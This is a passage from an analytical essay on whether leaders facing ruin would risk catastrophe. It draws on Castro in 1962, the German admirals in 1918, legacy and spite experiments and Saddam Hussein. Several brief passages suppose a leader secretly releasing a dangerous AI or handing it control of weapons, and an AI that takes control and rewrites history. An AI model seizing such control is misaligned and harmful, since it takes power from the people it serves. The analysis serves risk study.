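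Castro argued as though the war had already begun, whereas Khrushchev still expected the cause to have a future. He told Castro that communism would eventually triumph worldwide, so he thought a compromise only postponed victory. Believing in the cause made it easier for him to retreat. He also had his own country and his own life to protect, and in October 1962 he was not a doomed leader. His son Sergei recalled that Khrushchev called the idea in Castro's letter insane and complained that Castro wanted "to drag us with him". Sergei told the story years later and may have wanted to make his father look like the sane one, but his account fits Khrushchev's reply.

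Castro objected to that reply. According to Alekseev's *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), he said he had proposed a strike only if the Americans attacked Cuba and Soviet people there were dying alongside Cubans. Alekseev answered that Moscow had understood the condition, but that even then nobody should use nuclear weapons mechanically, without looking for other means.

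Once the danger eased, Castro behaved less like a man determined to die and showed that he was willing to bargain. On 28 October he told Khrushchev that Cuban anti-aircraft batteries would hold their fire during the negotiations, although he refused to allow inspections on Cuban soil. Three days later Alekseev found him calmer. Castro said that Cuba had accepted Brazil's offer of mediation, provided that the United States met five demands, including giving up its naval base at Guantánamo. His readiness to see the United States destroyed seems to have depended heavily on his belief that Cuba was already lost.

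His later statements do not settle how he felt about it. In 1992 he said that he would have approved the use of short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion, and that the Kennedys would have done the same. In 2010 the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg asked him whether his advice to Khrushchev still seemed logical. He answered that, knowing what he knew now, "it wasn't worth it all", as Tamayo (2010) reports in *Comments were misinterpreted, Fidel Castro says*. He then claimed that Goldberg had missed his irony, and that he had been referring to a drunken Russian president who gave military secrets to the Americans. Goldberg and another person present insisted that the quotation was accurate.

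The 1962 letter is therefore the better evidence of what Castro wanted. It was secret, and Kennedy never learned of it, so it was not a deterrent threat. But Castro could not launch the missiles himself, and even the short-range weapons in Cuba were under a Soviet commander. He was asking someone else to start a nuclear war, which is easier than giving the order. He may also have been trying to make Khrushchev stand firm, and Khrushchev did treat the letter as a warning of how close an attack might be.

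### Values that people will not trade

Castro's idea that surrender was unthinkable resembles what some researchers call a sacred value, a commitment that people refuse to trade for material gain. Quillette's *How the Weak Prevail* (2026), an essay by a researcher who has studied people in war zones, gives devotion to God, homeland, family and honour as examples. It calls people "devoted actors" if they hold such values and identify so strongly with a group that they hardly separate its fate from their own.

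In Iraq, the researcher's team compared several fighting groups, including the Islamic State (ISIS), Kurdish forces and Shia militias. The groups most willing to take casualties and keep fighting were those with the most devoted actors, not those with the best equipment or training. Rival fighters also judged these groups to be more formidable than their material strength suggested. In studies elsewhere, including brain research, sacred values combined with strong identification produced more willingness to sacrifice than either did alone.

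A 2025 survey in Gaza classified about one in five residents as devoted actors, meaning that they identified with Palestine, treated certain political and religious arrangements as sacred, and said they were ready to make substantial sacrifices to defend them. Because the definition includes this readiness, the figure cannot show that sacred values cause sacrifice. The survey also found that support for Hamas, which had governed Gaza, had fallen, while a large plurality still shared its core goals. In camps around Mosul for people displaced by the war with ISIS, support for ISIS had also fallen, but support for a Sunni Arab state under strict religious law remained strong.

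Leaders might be more devoted than their fighters, since movements often promote their most committed members, or less devoted, since people who rise to the top usually have to bargain. Research has not settled which is more common. Studies of fighters and civilians also measure how much people will suffer for a cause themselves, whereas leaders decide how much others will suffer. Someone who would gladly die for a homeland might still refuse to have its cities burned.

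Sacred values can also lead people to refuse a gamble, as when a parent will not accept any risk to a child, however small. The effect on a leader depends on which act would violate the value. A leader who considers surrender forbidden may gamble however poor the odds, while one who considers killing innocent people forbidden may refuse even a gamble that would probably succeed.

The essay probably overstates how rigid these commitments are when it claims that no amount of coercion can change them. Castro's letter was uncompromising, but he was discussing mediation within a week. The essay's account of Iraq also shows commanders weighing losses. Kurdish forces drove ISIS fighters back at the village of Kudilah, then abandoned it to them because Kurdish commanders would not lose more men for an Arab village that its own side could not defend.

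Iran's leaders may have faced a similar conflict in 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked the country. The essay argues that only a minority of Iranians share the most sacred commitments of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects the clerical regime. These include a strict religious order, supported by missiles and a nuclear programme. These commitments may explain why the regime did not simply give in under bombardment. But there was a ceasefire by late April, and leaders could have wanted one to spare the country, to save the regime or to gain time to rearm, so it is weak evidence of their priorities.

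### Is extinction worse than subjugation?

Leaders who care about their nation may still disagree about whether it is better for it to be conquered or destroyed. A conquered people can outlast its rulers, recover its freedom and change its mind about what it wants. Extinction rules all of that out and also kills people in countries that had no part in the quarrel. This is the strongest reason for a patriot to accept defeat, and Khrushchev's confidence that communism would eventually win was a partisan version of it.

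One argument for resisting whatever the consequences is that survival is not the only thing worth having. Some conquerors enslave or murder the people they defeat, and a conquest might last so long that nobody alive could expect to see its end. There is also a strategic argument that a country known to prefer submission to any risk of destruction is easy to threaten, so being willing to run the risk may preserve both its freedom and its life. This is a reason to make a deterrent threat, but if the threat fails and the choice is between defeat and catastrophe, carrying it out cannot restore the freedom it was meant to protect.

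Even someone who thinks extinction is much worse than conquest may choose to risk it. Suppose that a patriot who doesn't care about personal survival faces the same odds as the leader in the simple model, with a 20% chance of preventing conquest and a 10% chance of extinction. The patriot should gamble unless extinction is at least three times as bad as conquest, and at exactly three times the two options are equal. This break-even point is the same as an enmity of 1/3 in the race models. If the chance of extinction is only 1%, the patriot should gamble unless extinction is more than 21 times as bad.

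The answer therefore depends on what the leader expects defeat to be like, which the enemy can influence. At Appomattox in April 1865, Grant let Lee's men go home, hoping that such generous terms would persuade the remaining Confederate armies to surrender instead of breaking up into guerrilla bands. The previous summer he had advised hanging Mosby's men without trial, which gave any of them who believed he meant it much less reason to surrender.

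## Does the wish to be remembered well hold leaders back?

Some leaders who have lost everything else still hope that later generations will think well of them. Unlike concern for a family, a nation or a cause, this hope depends on someone being left to remember them. A reputation may survive defeat undamaged, since people can admire a ruler whose state has gone, but human extinction would certainly end it. A leader who wants to be remembered well therefore has a selfish reason to want humanity to survive, even if they love nobody.

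### Imagining a world without successors

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Scheffler (2012) asks how much depends on our assumption that other people will live on after us. By "afterlife" he means only the lives of other people on earth after one's own death. He imagines that you will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after you die. You would never experience the disaster, yet Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to it. Cancer researchers might see little point in a cure that patients could use only briefly. Reformers and builders might feel the same about their work, and people would probably want fewer children. Knowing that they themselves will die doesn't stop people from doing these things now, so Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

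The asteroid also kills everyone we love, which would be horrifying in itself, so Scheffler removes that factor by borrowing the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early, but humanity will end with the last generation. He finds it plausible that people in such a world would sink into apathy and despair and lose confidence in the value of much of what they did. If so, our confidence in what we do depends on strangers who do not exist yet. Scheffler thinks people would still see a catastrophe even if robots were certain to look after them in old age, so the fear of growing old without care would not fully explain their reaction.

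Scheffler also explains why people want others to remember them. If friends, children or compatriots live on, a dying person can imagine a future in which they would still have a place. He compares that future to a party one had to leave early, and a future without those people to a gathering of strangers. A leader who hopes for a chapter in the school history books wants something similar on a larger scale.

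The argument suggests that someone with a week to live still has something to lose, but not that they would die to keep it. Scheffler compares how people's enthusiasm for their activities is affected by the prospect that everyone now alive will eventually die and by the prospect that humanity will end. A leader who expects to be hanged next week faces something much more urgent than ordinary mortality. Scheffler acknowledges that many people are terrified of death, and that relief from severe pain would probably matter just as much in a world without a future. A gamble offers a doomed leader a chance to escape both death and severe pain.

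He does not claim that everyone shares the attitudes he describes. In James's novel, a few people escape the general despair because they lack imagination or are overwhelmingly egotistical. A ruler who has clung to power until it ruined him may have more in common with them than with a cancer researcher.

### Replies to Scheffler

Scheffler's lectures became a book, *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), with replies from other philosophers. According to a review of the same title, Susan Wolf accepts that news of humanity's end would be deeply unsettling at first, but thinks people should eventually "snap out of it". She discusses Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the expanding universe will one day end. Alvy has plenty of time to do something useful, and Wolf thinks he would even if the world were going to end in his lifetime. People could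 go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping each other.

If Wolf is right, a leader could put humanity's future at risk and still see a point in the rest of his own life. That would weaken one motive for restraint, though she does not suggest that extinction would be acceptable. In another review titled *Death and the Afterlife*, Lerner (2015) notes that Scheffler admitted he had no solution to the Alvy Singer problem.

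Harry Frankfurt questions whether the wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies, since natural selection may have given it to us. But a desire's origin makes little difference to what a leader will do, and Scheffler points out that an evolutionary explanation of parental love would not show that the love isn't real. Frankfurt also thinks people facing the end of humanity might go on caring about whatever they value for its own sake, which is more worrying because some leaders value power that way.

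Niko Kolodny's reply concerns Scheffler's separate claim that living for ever would make our activities seem less valuable, because nothing would be urgent. Kolodny argues that even immortals would face deadlines, since they could miss a unique chance and regret it for ever. If Scheffler is right, the escape from ageing that a leader might hope to get from a powerful AI is worth less than it seems, but few leaders are likely to refuse it for that reason.

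Lerner objects that Scheffler cites no psychological research and that nobody can foresee how people would react to the end of the world. Lerner adds that he would take great care of his own safety if everyone were going to die soon after him. He also reports that, under pressure from the critics, Scheffler conceded that things might be different if we thought our successors would be "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved". Some doomed leaders think this of the people who will replace them, and a future full of such people would hardly console them for their own deaths.

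### What people give up for a legacy

Wade-Benzoni (2006), in *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, proposed that helping future generations satisfies a wish for a kind of immortality. She predicted that people thinking about death would be more generous to future generations than to needy people alive today. Later experiments by her and others, described in *It's Only a Matter of Time*, supported part of this idea. People normally give less to others who will benefit only in the future, but reminders of death reversed this tendency. Herbert, in *Legacy in Mind*, explains that the generosity came from a hope of connecting with future generations and living on through them.

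*Leaving a legacy*, by Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky, reports six experiments comparing the effects of passing on benefits and passing on burdens. Passing on burdens made people care more about their legacy, feel more guilt and shame, and act more generously. A leader may therefore respond differently if an adviser describes an untrusted AI as a danger left to the next generation rather than as a possible victory.

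The most detailed results come from Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*. In a pilot study, 245 Americans answered questions about how much they cared about their legacy, then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give to an environmental charity. The quarter who cared least gave $1.75 on average, and the quarter who cared most gave $3.41. People who care about their legacy may differ in other ways, so Zaval and colleagues ran an experiment with 312 new participants. Half first wrote a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for. The essay writers gave $3.34 on average, compared with $2.31 for the rest, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

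This is a modest but real gain from a few minutes of writing. The instructions asked people how they would have a positive impact on future generations, for example by teaching skills, so the essay may have worked by making them think about helping others. The other participants wrote nothing, so any essay about kindness might have had the same effect. Zaval and colleagues found only weak evidence that a stronger wish for a legacy explained the larger donations. Two of their three questions measuring that wish were also about leaving something positive behind, and only one was about whether people cared what future generations thought of them. A tyrant who wants to be admired after his death might agree strongly with only that question.

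In follow-up experiments, thinking about one's legacy seemed to change people's behaviour only when they felt some control over the future. A leader who can personally release a dangerous AI has a great deal of control, but he may feel he has none if he believes a rival will release one anyway.

The work on death reminders has a larger problem, because a famous result in the same tradition failed to replicate. In 1994, researchers reported that thinking about death makes people defend their own culture's values more strongly. In the fourth of the Center for Open Science's Many Labs projects, 21 laboratories, some advised by the original researchers, repeated the test with 2,220 participants. The combined effect was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, and the advice made no visible difference.

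*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* is closer to the question of legacy because its two experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, also measured concern for other people. The predicted effects did not appear. In a *Registered Replication Report*, researchers in 22 laboratories did get 3,447 participants to think more about death, but the disputed claim is that thinking about death changes how people treat others.

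None of these teams repeated Wade-Benzoni's experiments, so her findings might still be correct. Until someone does, they are a weak basis for expecting a leader to become generous as death approaches. Zaval's result is somewhat more reliable because it does not depend on reminders of death, but giving up a dollar is much easier than giving up a last chance to live.

### Leaders who cannot be re-elected

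A president in a final term will not face voters again but still has reason to care about how history will remember them. If that concern restrained presidents as much as the need to win votes does, a final-term president should be about as cautious as one seeking re-election.

The record suggests that the wish to be remembered well does not hold leaders back. Democracies almost never fight each other, but in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017) found that two democracies are as prone to conflict as a pair that includes an autocracy when at least one of them limits its leader's time in office. Using data on 177 countries from 1816 to 2001, they also found that in countries with a two-term limit, conflicts are more likely in the second term than in the first. They attribute the pattern to electoral incentives, because voters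 punish leaders for costly conflicts and a leader who cannot run again has less to fear from them.

Unlike doomed leaders, most final-term presidents can expect a comfortable retirement, with time to write memoirs and enjoy public respect. This gives them more reason than a condemned person to protect their good name, so the extra conflicts in final terms are a discouraging sign that the wish to be remembered well may not hold leaders back. But the comparison does not measure how much any leader cared about their place in history. Leaders who win a second term also differ from those who lose, and some disputes take years to turn violent.

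Concern for legacy may even be part of the cause. A president who faces no more elections might start a conflict because a victory would improve how they are remembered. The pattern would then come from a strong wish for reputation pushing leaders towards war, rather than from a wish too weak to restrain them.

### A battle for the honour of the fleet

The German admirals of October 1918 are a clearer case of leaders gambling for the sake of their reputation. Their government had asked President Wilson to help arrange an armistice, and on 20 October it accepted his condition that Germany end the submarine campaign. Two days later Admiral Reinhard Scheer, head of the naval command, sent word of a different plan to the fleet commander, Franz von Hipper. The whole fleet would attack in the southern North Sea, with raids on the Thames and the coast of Flanders to draw out the British. Scheer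 did not tell the government. The British had 35 modern battleships to Germany's 18, and about twice as many vessels overall.

An unsigned article on the site Weapons and Warfare quotes the admirals' reasons. Hipper preferred an honourable battle, even a "death struggle", to an inglorious end for the fleet. His chief of staff, Adolf von Trotha, wanted to go down with honour. Scheer thought the navy's honour and existence required the fleet to fight, even if a battle could not significantly change the course of events. The admirals also had a future audience in mind. Some writers credit Trotha, and others Scheer, with the much-quoted claim that even a fight to the death would lay the foundation for a new German fleet.

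If that was the whole reason, the admirals were ready to sacrifice thousands of lives for the navy's reputation among later Germans. But they may have had other motives. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The Scuttling of the German Fleet 1919*, the planners also hoped that success would prevent a complete surrender or win better armistice terms. Some historians think the admirals wanted to wreck the negotiations and discredit the new government, which the battle would have done whichever side won. After the war, Scheer wrote that the attack would probably have had a good chance of success. By then he had reason to make the plan sound sensible, and his reported remark about the course of events fits badly with that claim.

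Personal fear explains little here. Peace threatened the admirals with the end of their fleet and perhaps their careers, but they were not doomed leaders, and the battle would have put Hipper, aboard his flagship, in far more danger than an armistice.

On the evening of 29 October, as the ships assembled, sailors on several of the largest refused orders because they were convinced their officers meant to sacrifice them to sabotage the armistice. The refusals led Hipper to cancel the attack the next day. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Sailors' Uprising in Wilhelmshaven (November 6, 1918)*, the navy arrested around 1,000 men, and the protests grew into an armed revolt of about 40,000 soldiers, sailors and workers. Torpedo-boat and submarine crews had stayed loyal, so some men would have sailed. Those who refused would have risked their lives for a naval reputation that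 offered them little.

### Approval, glory and mere memory

The admirals wanted glory, meaning admiration for their daring or greatness, and a quiet surrender offers little of that. A leader may instead want approval, hoping later generations will judge that they acted well. Others may want only to be remembered, even with hatred.

Extinction would defeat all of these wishes, but whether each would hold a leader back depends on what the leader expects from surrender. The table below scores how well a leader would be remembered, from 5 (best) to −5 (worst), with 0 for no memory at all. The scores are invented, and the odds are those of the simple model, a 20% chance of rescue and a 10% chance of catastrophe.

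| What the leader wants | Score if they settle | Score if rescued | Score if they gamble and lose the war | Threshold weight if catastrophe kills everyone | Threshold weight if people survive under AI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, expecting a fair judgment | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | about 0.29 |
| Approval, expecting infamy | −5 | 5 | −5 | none is enough | none is enough |
| Glory | 0 | 5 | 3 | none is enough | none is enough |
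| Any memory at all | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 | none is enough |

A leader who wants approval and expects to be judged fairly has a good reputation to lose. The gamble has a 20% chance of raising the leader's reputation score by one point and a 10% chance of lowering it by four, for an average loss of 0.2. The threshold weight on reputation for refusing the gamble is 1. If the AI takes control but leaves people alive, the survivors will blame whoever released it, so the score falls to −5 and a much weaker concern for reputation is enough to stop the leader.

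The wish to be remembered well has the opposite effect on a leader who expects infamy. If the victors are going to remember him as a monster, extinction would at least leave no one to condemn him, so the more he cares about his name, the more attractive a gamble that risks extinction becomes. Telling a doomed leader that history will condemn him whatever he does could be dangerous, because condemnation deters him only if he can still avoid or reduce it.

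A leader who wants glory has little to lose by fighting on. Extinction would leave no one to admire him, but he expects no admiration if he surrenders either. Fighting on might bring him some even in defeat, and the admirals were counting on that. A wish for glory could restrain a leader who already had a reputation for greatness and feared losing it, though people who win glory by taking risks may not see caution as a way to keep it.

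Only extinction would frustrate a leader who wants to be remembered, whether well or badly. If people survived under an AI's control, they would never forget the person who gave it power.

Much also depends on whose opinion the leader values. Umezu reportedly feared the world's derision, and if he really did, he cared what strangers and enemies thought of him. Magda Goebbels wanted her son to remember his parents with pride, and the admirals cared about the next generation of German sailors. Leaders who care only about their own side's opinion may expect praise for an act that horrifies everyone else. But extinction would kill those admirers too, so even these leaders have some reason to avoid it.

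Approval can restrain a leader only if people also find out what he did. The admirals kept their plan from the government, and a leader could hand an AI control of weapons or factories just as secretly, hoping that anything that went wrong would look like an accident or the enemy's work. An AI in control might also write the histories. Scheffler doubts that a new species of nonhuman persons would console us as much as the survival of our own, though it might be some comfort. But a leader who wanted only a flattering record might be satisfied with an AI that promised to keep one.

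## When do indifference and spite take over?

A leader who wants a good name, a living child or a surviving country has some reason to care what happens after death. The best-known denial of any such reason is "après moi, le déluge" (after me, the flood), traditionally credited to Louis XV of France. In another version, his favourite, Madame de Pompadour, said "after us" to a downcast Louis. The idea is much older. The Roman historian Cassius Dio wrote that the emperor Tiberius often quoted an anonymous Greek verse, "when I am dead, let earth be mixed with fire". Cicero argued from the same verse that we must owe something to those who will live later, because everyone condemns people who say they wouldn't mind the whole world burning after their death.

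The verse expresses indifference, because the speaker doesn't ask for a fire. Suetonius, another Roman writer, claims that when someone recited it to Nero, the emperor replied that he would rather see it happen while he was alive, and then had Rome set alight. Suetonius was hostile to Nero and wrote more than fifty years after the fire, so the story may well be false. But Nero's reply in the story is spiteful, because he wants to see the fire happen.

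In the simple model, indifference and spite lead to different choices only once rescue is impossible. Good evidence of spite is therefore a destructive act that could not rescue the leader, had no military use and protected nothing the leader cared about. The last condition matters because Magda Goebbels said she was sparing her children a worse life, and Castro argued he was protecting the Soviet Union.

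### Paying to destroy other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, ran a small version of this test on 116 people, mostly students, seated at computers in groups of four. The players won money by betting, and two in each group also received extra money purely because their surnames came first in the alphabet. These favoured players had about £11 each on average and the others about £6. Everyone could then anonymously delete other players' money, with no gain to themselves, by giving up between 2p and 25p of their own for each pound deleted, depending on the session.

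Even so, 62.5% of the players deleted some of the others' money, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings to these deletions. At the highest price, players spent about 15% of their own earnings on deleting other people's. The price had no clear effect on whether players deleted money.

Most of these players seem to have resented unfairness, unlike Suetonius's Nero. They tended to take most from the richest, and the players without a gift were much harder on gifts than on money won by betting. One favoured player, who wrote "So I fried them first", had expected the others to attack.

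The rules also capped players' losses, much as a doomed leader's punishment is capped. No player's balance could fall below zero, so those who expected to lose everything could destroy money at no further cost. But among the players who destroyed money, those who ended up bankrupt destroyed only slightly more than the rest, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence about doomed people, since many of the bankrupt players may not have expected to go bankrupt.

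*The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2008) tested whether people harm others who have not treated them unfairly. Forty students earned money by rating magazine advertisements and, after each round, could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's pay, at no cost or gain to themselves. When partners could see who was responsible, 8.5% of decisions destroyed something. When random losses could hide who was responsible, 39.4% did. In both versions destruction jumped in the final round, when the partner could no longer retaliate, just as no one can later punish a doomed leader.

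Abbink and Sadrieh attributed the destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, but acknowledged that some players might have expected an attack and struck first. Later experiments suggest that fear of attack explains much of the destruction. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews a game in which players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to hit back. The destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power and zero when only one did. In other games where only one side could do harm, the rates were 4%, 11% and 15.5%.

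Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, asked 300 students whether they would destroy a partner's money if the partner had destroyed theirs, and if the partner had not. About 45% never destroyed anything, and another 45% did so only if the partner had. Five people, or 1.7%, destroyed money in every situation. The experiment also found no significant difference between hidden and open destruction, although it was large enough to have a good chance of detecting one.

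Fear can't explain every choice to harm others. In Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye*, only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect, so nobody could protect themselves by striking first. Almost half of the players still paid to destroy other people's money, and three in four seemed to target players according to their wealth. Envy and anger at unfairness seem common, but few people seem to want to harm others who are neither a threat nor better off.

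### Surveys about wanting chaos

Researchers can use surveys to ask about destruction on a scale they could not allow in a laboratory. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues (2021) used large representative surveys in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States to study the "need for chaos", a desire to destroy the established order. One statement used to measure it is "I get a kick when natural disasters strike in foreign countries". Another describes fantasising about a disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again.

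Estimates of how many people feel this way vary widely. Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory* reports that 40% of respondents "did not disagree" with the thought "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions, a figure that would include anyone who chose a neutral answer. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* reports that about 15% of Americans desire chaos, while Outside the Beltway's *Burn it All Down* reports that one of the researchers, Michael Bang Petersen, put the share at nearly a third. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, note that the most common score on the original scale in earlier work was the lowest possible. A few people also give outrageous answers as a joke, which can badly distort an estimate when the true share is small.

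Agreeing that institutions should burn is also very different from wanting people to die. A voter who despises parliament might agree without wishing anyone harm.

The larger problem is that many chaos-seekers expect to gain something. Arceneaux and colleagues describe people who feel pushed to the margins of society and see chaos as a way to overturn the hierarchy and rise within it. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, also describe a wish to "burn down" the political order in the hope of gaining status. Such people are gambling for a better position, much like a leader gambling for resurrection. Bertrams and Krispenz found that enjoying destruction and wanting chaos in order to rebuild were separate but strongly related attitudes, and only enjoying destruction fits Nero's reply.

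They also regard the need for chaos as a state of mind rather than a fixed trait. It may develop when people who care a lot about status feel rejected or threatened. If so, a leader who showed no sign of it while in power could develop it while losing power.

### From pocket money to catastrophe

Some critics doubt that these games involve destruction at all. In *And Everyone Who Supports Vaccinations is Motivated by a Desire to Stab* (The Big Questions, 2012), a blogger argues that destroying a claim on wealth only hands the wealth to someone else, since the money a player deletes stays with whoever was paying for the experiment. The blogger suggests letting people destroy candy bars instead, and suspects they would behave better.

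Zizzo and Oswald accept that larger sums might change behaviour, but they doubt it. They point to ultimatum games, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People turn down unfair offers in much the same way whether the sum is small or large. Jeon and Mago cite an experiment in which destruction was only slightly lower when the money was real than when it was imaginary.

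Neither comparison involves anything close to a catastrophe. A player who gives up 25p to delete a stranger's pound puts a negative weight of at least 0.25 on that pound, but we can't infer that the same player would give up £250,000 to burn down a stranger's £1 million house. The player never sees the victim, who goes home with at least £3, and the player's own children are in no danger. These differences suggest that spite would be rarer when the harm was real and enormous. But the players had also suffered nothing like the loss of a war, and none had spent years giving orders that killed people.

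The games are therefore more useful for understanding what makes people destructive than for estimating how many leaders would be. The best evidence for that estimate comes from rulers who had the means to do great harm.

### Saddam Hussein in 1991

Saddam Hussein faced defeat twice, and comparing the two is useful because he had far more dangerous weapons the first time. His army invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year in a four-day ground war. As the Iraqis lost Kuwait, they set fire to more than 600 of its oil wells, and the last fire burned until November.

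The Kuwaiti oil fires had some military use, since smoke made it harder for coalition aircraft to find their targets. Saddam also had an economic motive. He had accused Kuwait of driving down the price of oil by pumping too much, and burning its wells would keep a competitor out of the market. Neither explanation seems sufficient. Iraq did not need months of smoke to cover a retreat that took days, and Saddam could not have known that he would still be in power to benefit from higher prices. Revenge on a country he had failed to keep is the most natural explanation for the scale of the destruction, although he may also have wanted to show that he carried out his threats.

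If it was revenge, Saddam was not a doomed leader when he took it. The coalition stopped without marching on Baghdad, and he ruled for another twelve years. He probably had more hope in February 1991 than Hitler did when he ordered the destruction of German industry in March 1945. Saddam also destroyed an enemy's property, not what his own people needed to live.

Saddam Hussein was much more careful with his chemical and biological weapons. Moral objections are unlikely to explain this, because Iraq had used poison gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* quotes him on tape as saying that these weapons were all he had and that "I shall have to use them". The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, published a transcript in which he discusses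 an attack with Husayn Kamil, who ran the weapons programmes. Kamil asked whether to use missiles, fighter-bombers or other aircraft. Saddam wanted all of them launched against all their targets at zero hour. Yet every missile Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia had a conventional warhead.

A Washington Institute summary of a talk by the researcher David Palkki gives three explanations for why Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. The most widely accepted is that he feared American nuclear retaliation, which Secretary of State James Baker had hinted at that January. He may also have feared that a chemical attack would make the Americans decide to overthrow him. Or he may have wanted to use the weapons but been prevented by technical problems and American air power. Iraq's commanders were struggling to communicate and to supply their troops, and many of the munitions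 were unreliable.

Iraqi witnesses later supported the first explanation. According to MERIP's *Nuclear Counterproliferation in the Middle East* (1995), officials told the chief United Nations weapons inspector that they had ruled out these weapons after Baker's warning. Kamil told *Time* magazine that using them by mistake would have brought a nuclear response and that "Iraq will be exterminated". Both accounts date from 1995, when the witnesses had reason to please their audiences. The officials wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, and Kamil had just defected. Sagan (2000) argues that both supporters and opponents of America's deliberately vague nuclear threats have relied on inadequate evidence.

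A letter from President Bush, which Baker showed to Iraq's foreign minister, threatened the strongest possible response if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Saddam had the wells burned anyway but held back the weapons. He may have judged, correctly, that the Americans would not use nuclear weapons or march on Baghdad over burning wells. If so, he took revenge only where he thought he could survive it.

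Saddam's restraint doesn't show whether he still cared about Iraqis. If he held back because he feared nuclear retaliation, he may have feared for the great many Iraqis it would have killed, for himself, or for both.

### Orders for after his death

MERIP reports that Saddam Hussein's commanders had orders to launch chemical and biological attacks on enemy capitals and troops if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. Such an attack would probably have come too late to save him, and might well have come after his death.

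An order like this can still be rational as a deterrent if the enemy knows about it. Saddam had said something similar in public before the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Said to Have Standing Orders for Attack on Israel* reports that in April 1990 he told his officers they had "an advance order to hit back" if Israel bombed an Iraqi base or city, even without word from a top commander. Saddam was reportedly worried about an Israeli strike like the one that destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraqi media published his remark, so it was probably meant to deter Israel.

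The order about Baghdad is better evidence that Saddam wanted revenge for its own sake if he kept it secret throughout the war. Even then, he might have planned to reveal it in a crisis, or assumed that the Americans would guess. Nobody tested the order, so we can't know whether the commanders would have obeyed it.

### Saddam Hussein in 2003

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove Saddam from power, and this time he had good reason to expect ruin. Only a few of Iraq's own oil wells burned. He fled Baghdad, American troops killed his sons Uday and Qusay in July, and soldiers found him hiding near Tikrit in December. He gave himself up without firing a shot, and Iraq hanged him three years later.

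As far as anyone knows, Saddam lost everything in 2003 without trying to destroy Iraq as well. That doesn't show that he cared about Iraq more than Hitler cared about Germany. By then he no longer had the chemical and biological weapons of 1991, and the invaders reached the southern oil fields within days. He may also have hoped that an uprising would return him to power, in which case he would have wanted the wells himself.

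### Which rulers are prone to spite?

Some people may be more prone to spite in defeat than others. Althaus and Baumann observe in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history. They argue that such people often rise to power and, with advanced technology, could endanger humanity's survival.

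Some researchers use "malevolent" for people who clearly show very high levels of at least some of four traits, which would affect a doomed leader in different ways. Sadists enjoy other people's suffering, so sadism leads most directly to spite. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy, which makes indifference more likely and a terrible gamble easier to take. Machiavellian people manipulate others to get what they want, and might see no point in destruction that gains them nothing. Narcissists need admiration and have an inflated sense of their own importance, which could restrain a leader who still hoped for a good name or enrage one who felt that an ungrateful nation had let him down.

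These predictions are hard to test on real rulers. Althaus and Baumann warn that judging anyone's personality is uncertain, especially when the person is long dead. Biographers also infer a dictator's cruelty partly from the atrocities, so using that cruelty to explain the atrocities would be circular.

Research on ordinary people is of limited help. According to Jeon and Mago, studies of personality and destructive behaviour have mixed results. One linked dark traits to more destruction, while another found that people who were open to new experiences destroyed more and extraverts destroyed less. Bertrams and Krispenz found that people with a stronger need for chaos also scored higher on psychopathy. In Staněk's experiment, the spiteful players had less empathy than the others, but only five players were spiteful.

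Going by Goemans's figures, most doomed leaders have ruled in places where power changes hands by force, which gives ruthless people an advantage. They may therefore be less likely than average to care about others, and more likely to have an army used to carrying out brutal orders.

### What might bring it on

Humiliation is a plausible cause, since feeling rejected or losing status seems to encourage the need for chaos. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which some people worked but went unpaid under a discriminatory rule that ignored their performance. They destroyed more of their paid co-workers' earnings than people did under fairer rules, although the co-workers had not made the rule. Even people who didn't usually mind inequality did this. A leader who feels unjustly treated might similarly punish people who weren't responsible.

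Leaders who blame their own people may be especially dangerous, because their citizens' suffering may no longer give them a reason to stop fighting. Most leaders can still feel some loyalty to their citizens even when they hate the enemy. But Hitler, if Speer reported him accurately, had decided that the Germans were too weak to deserve survival.

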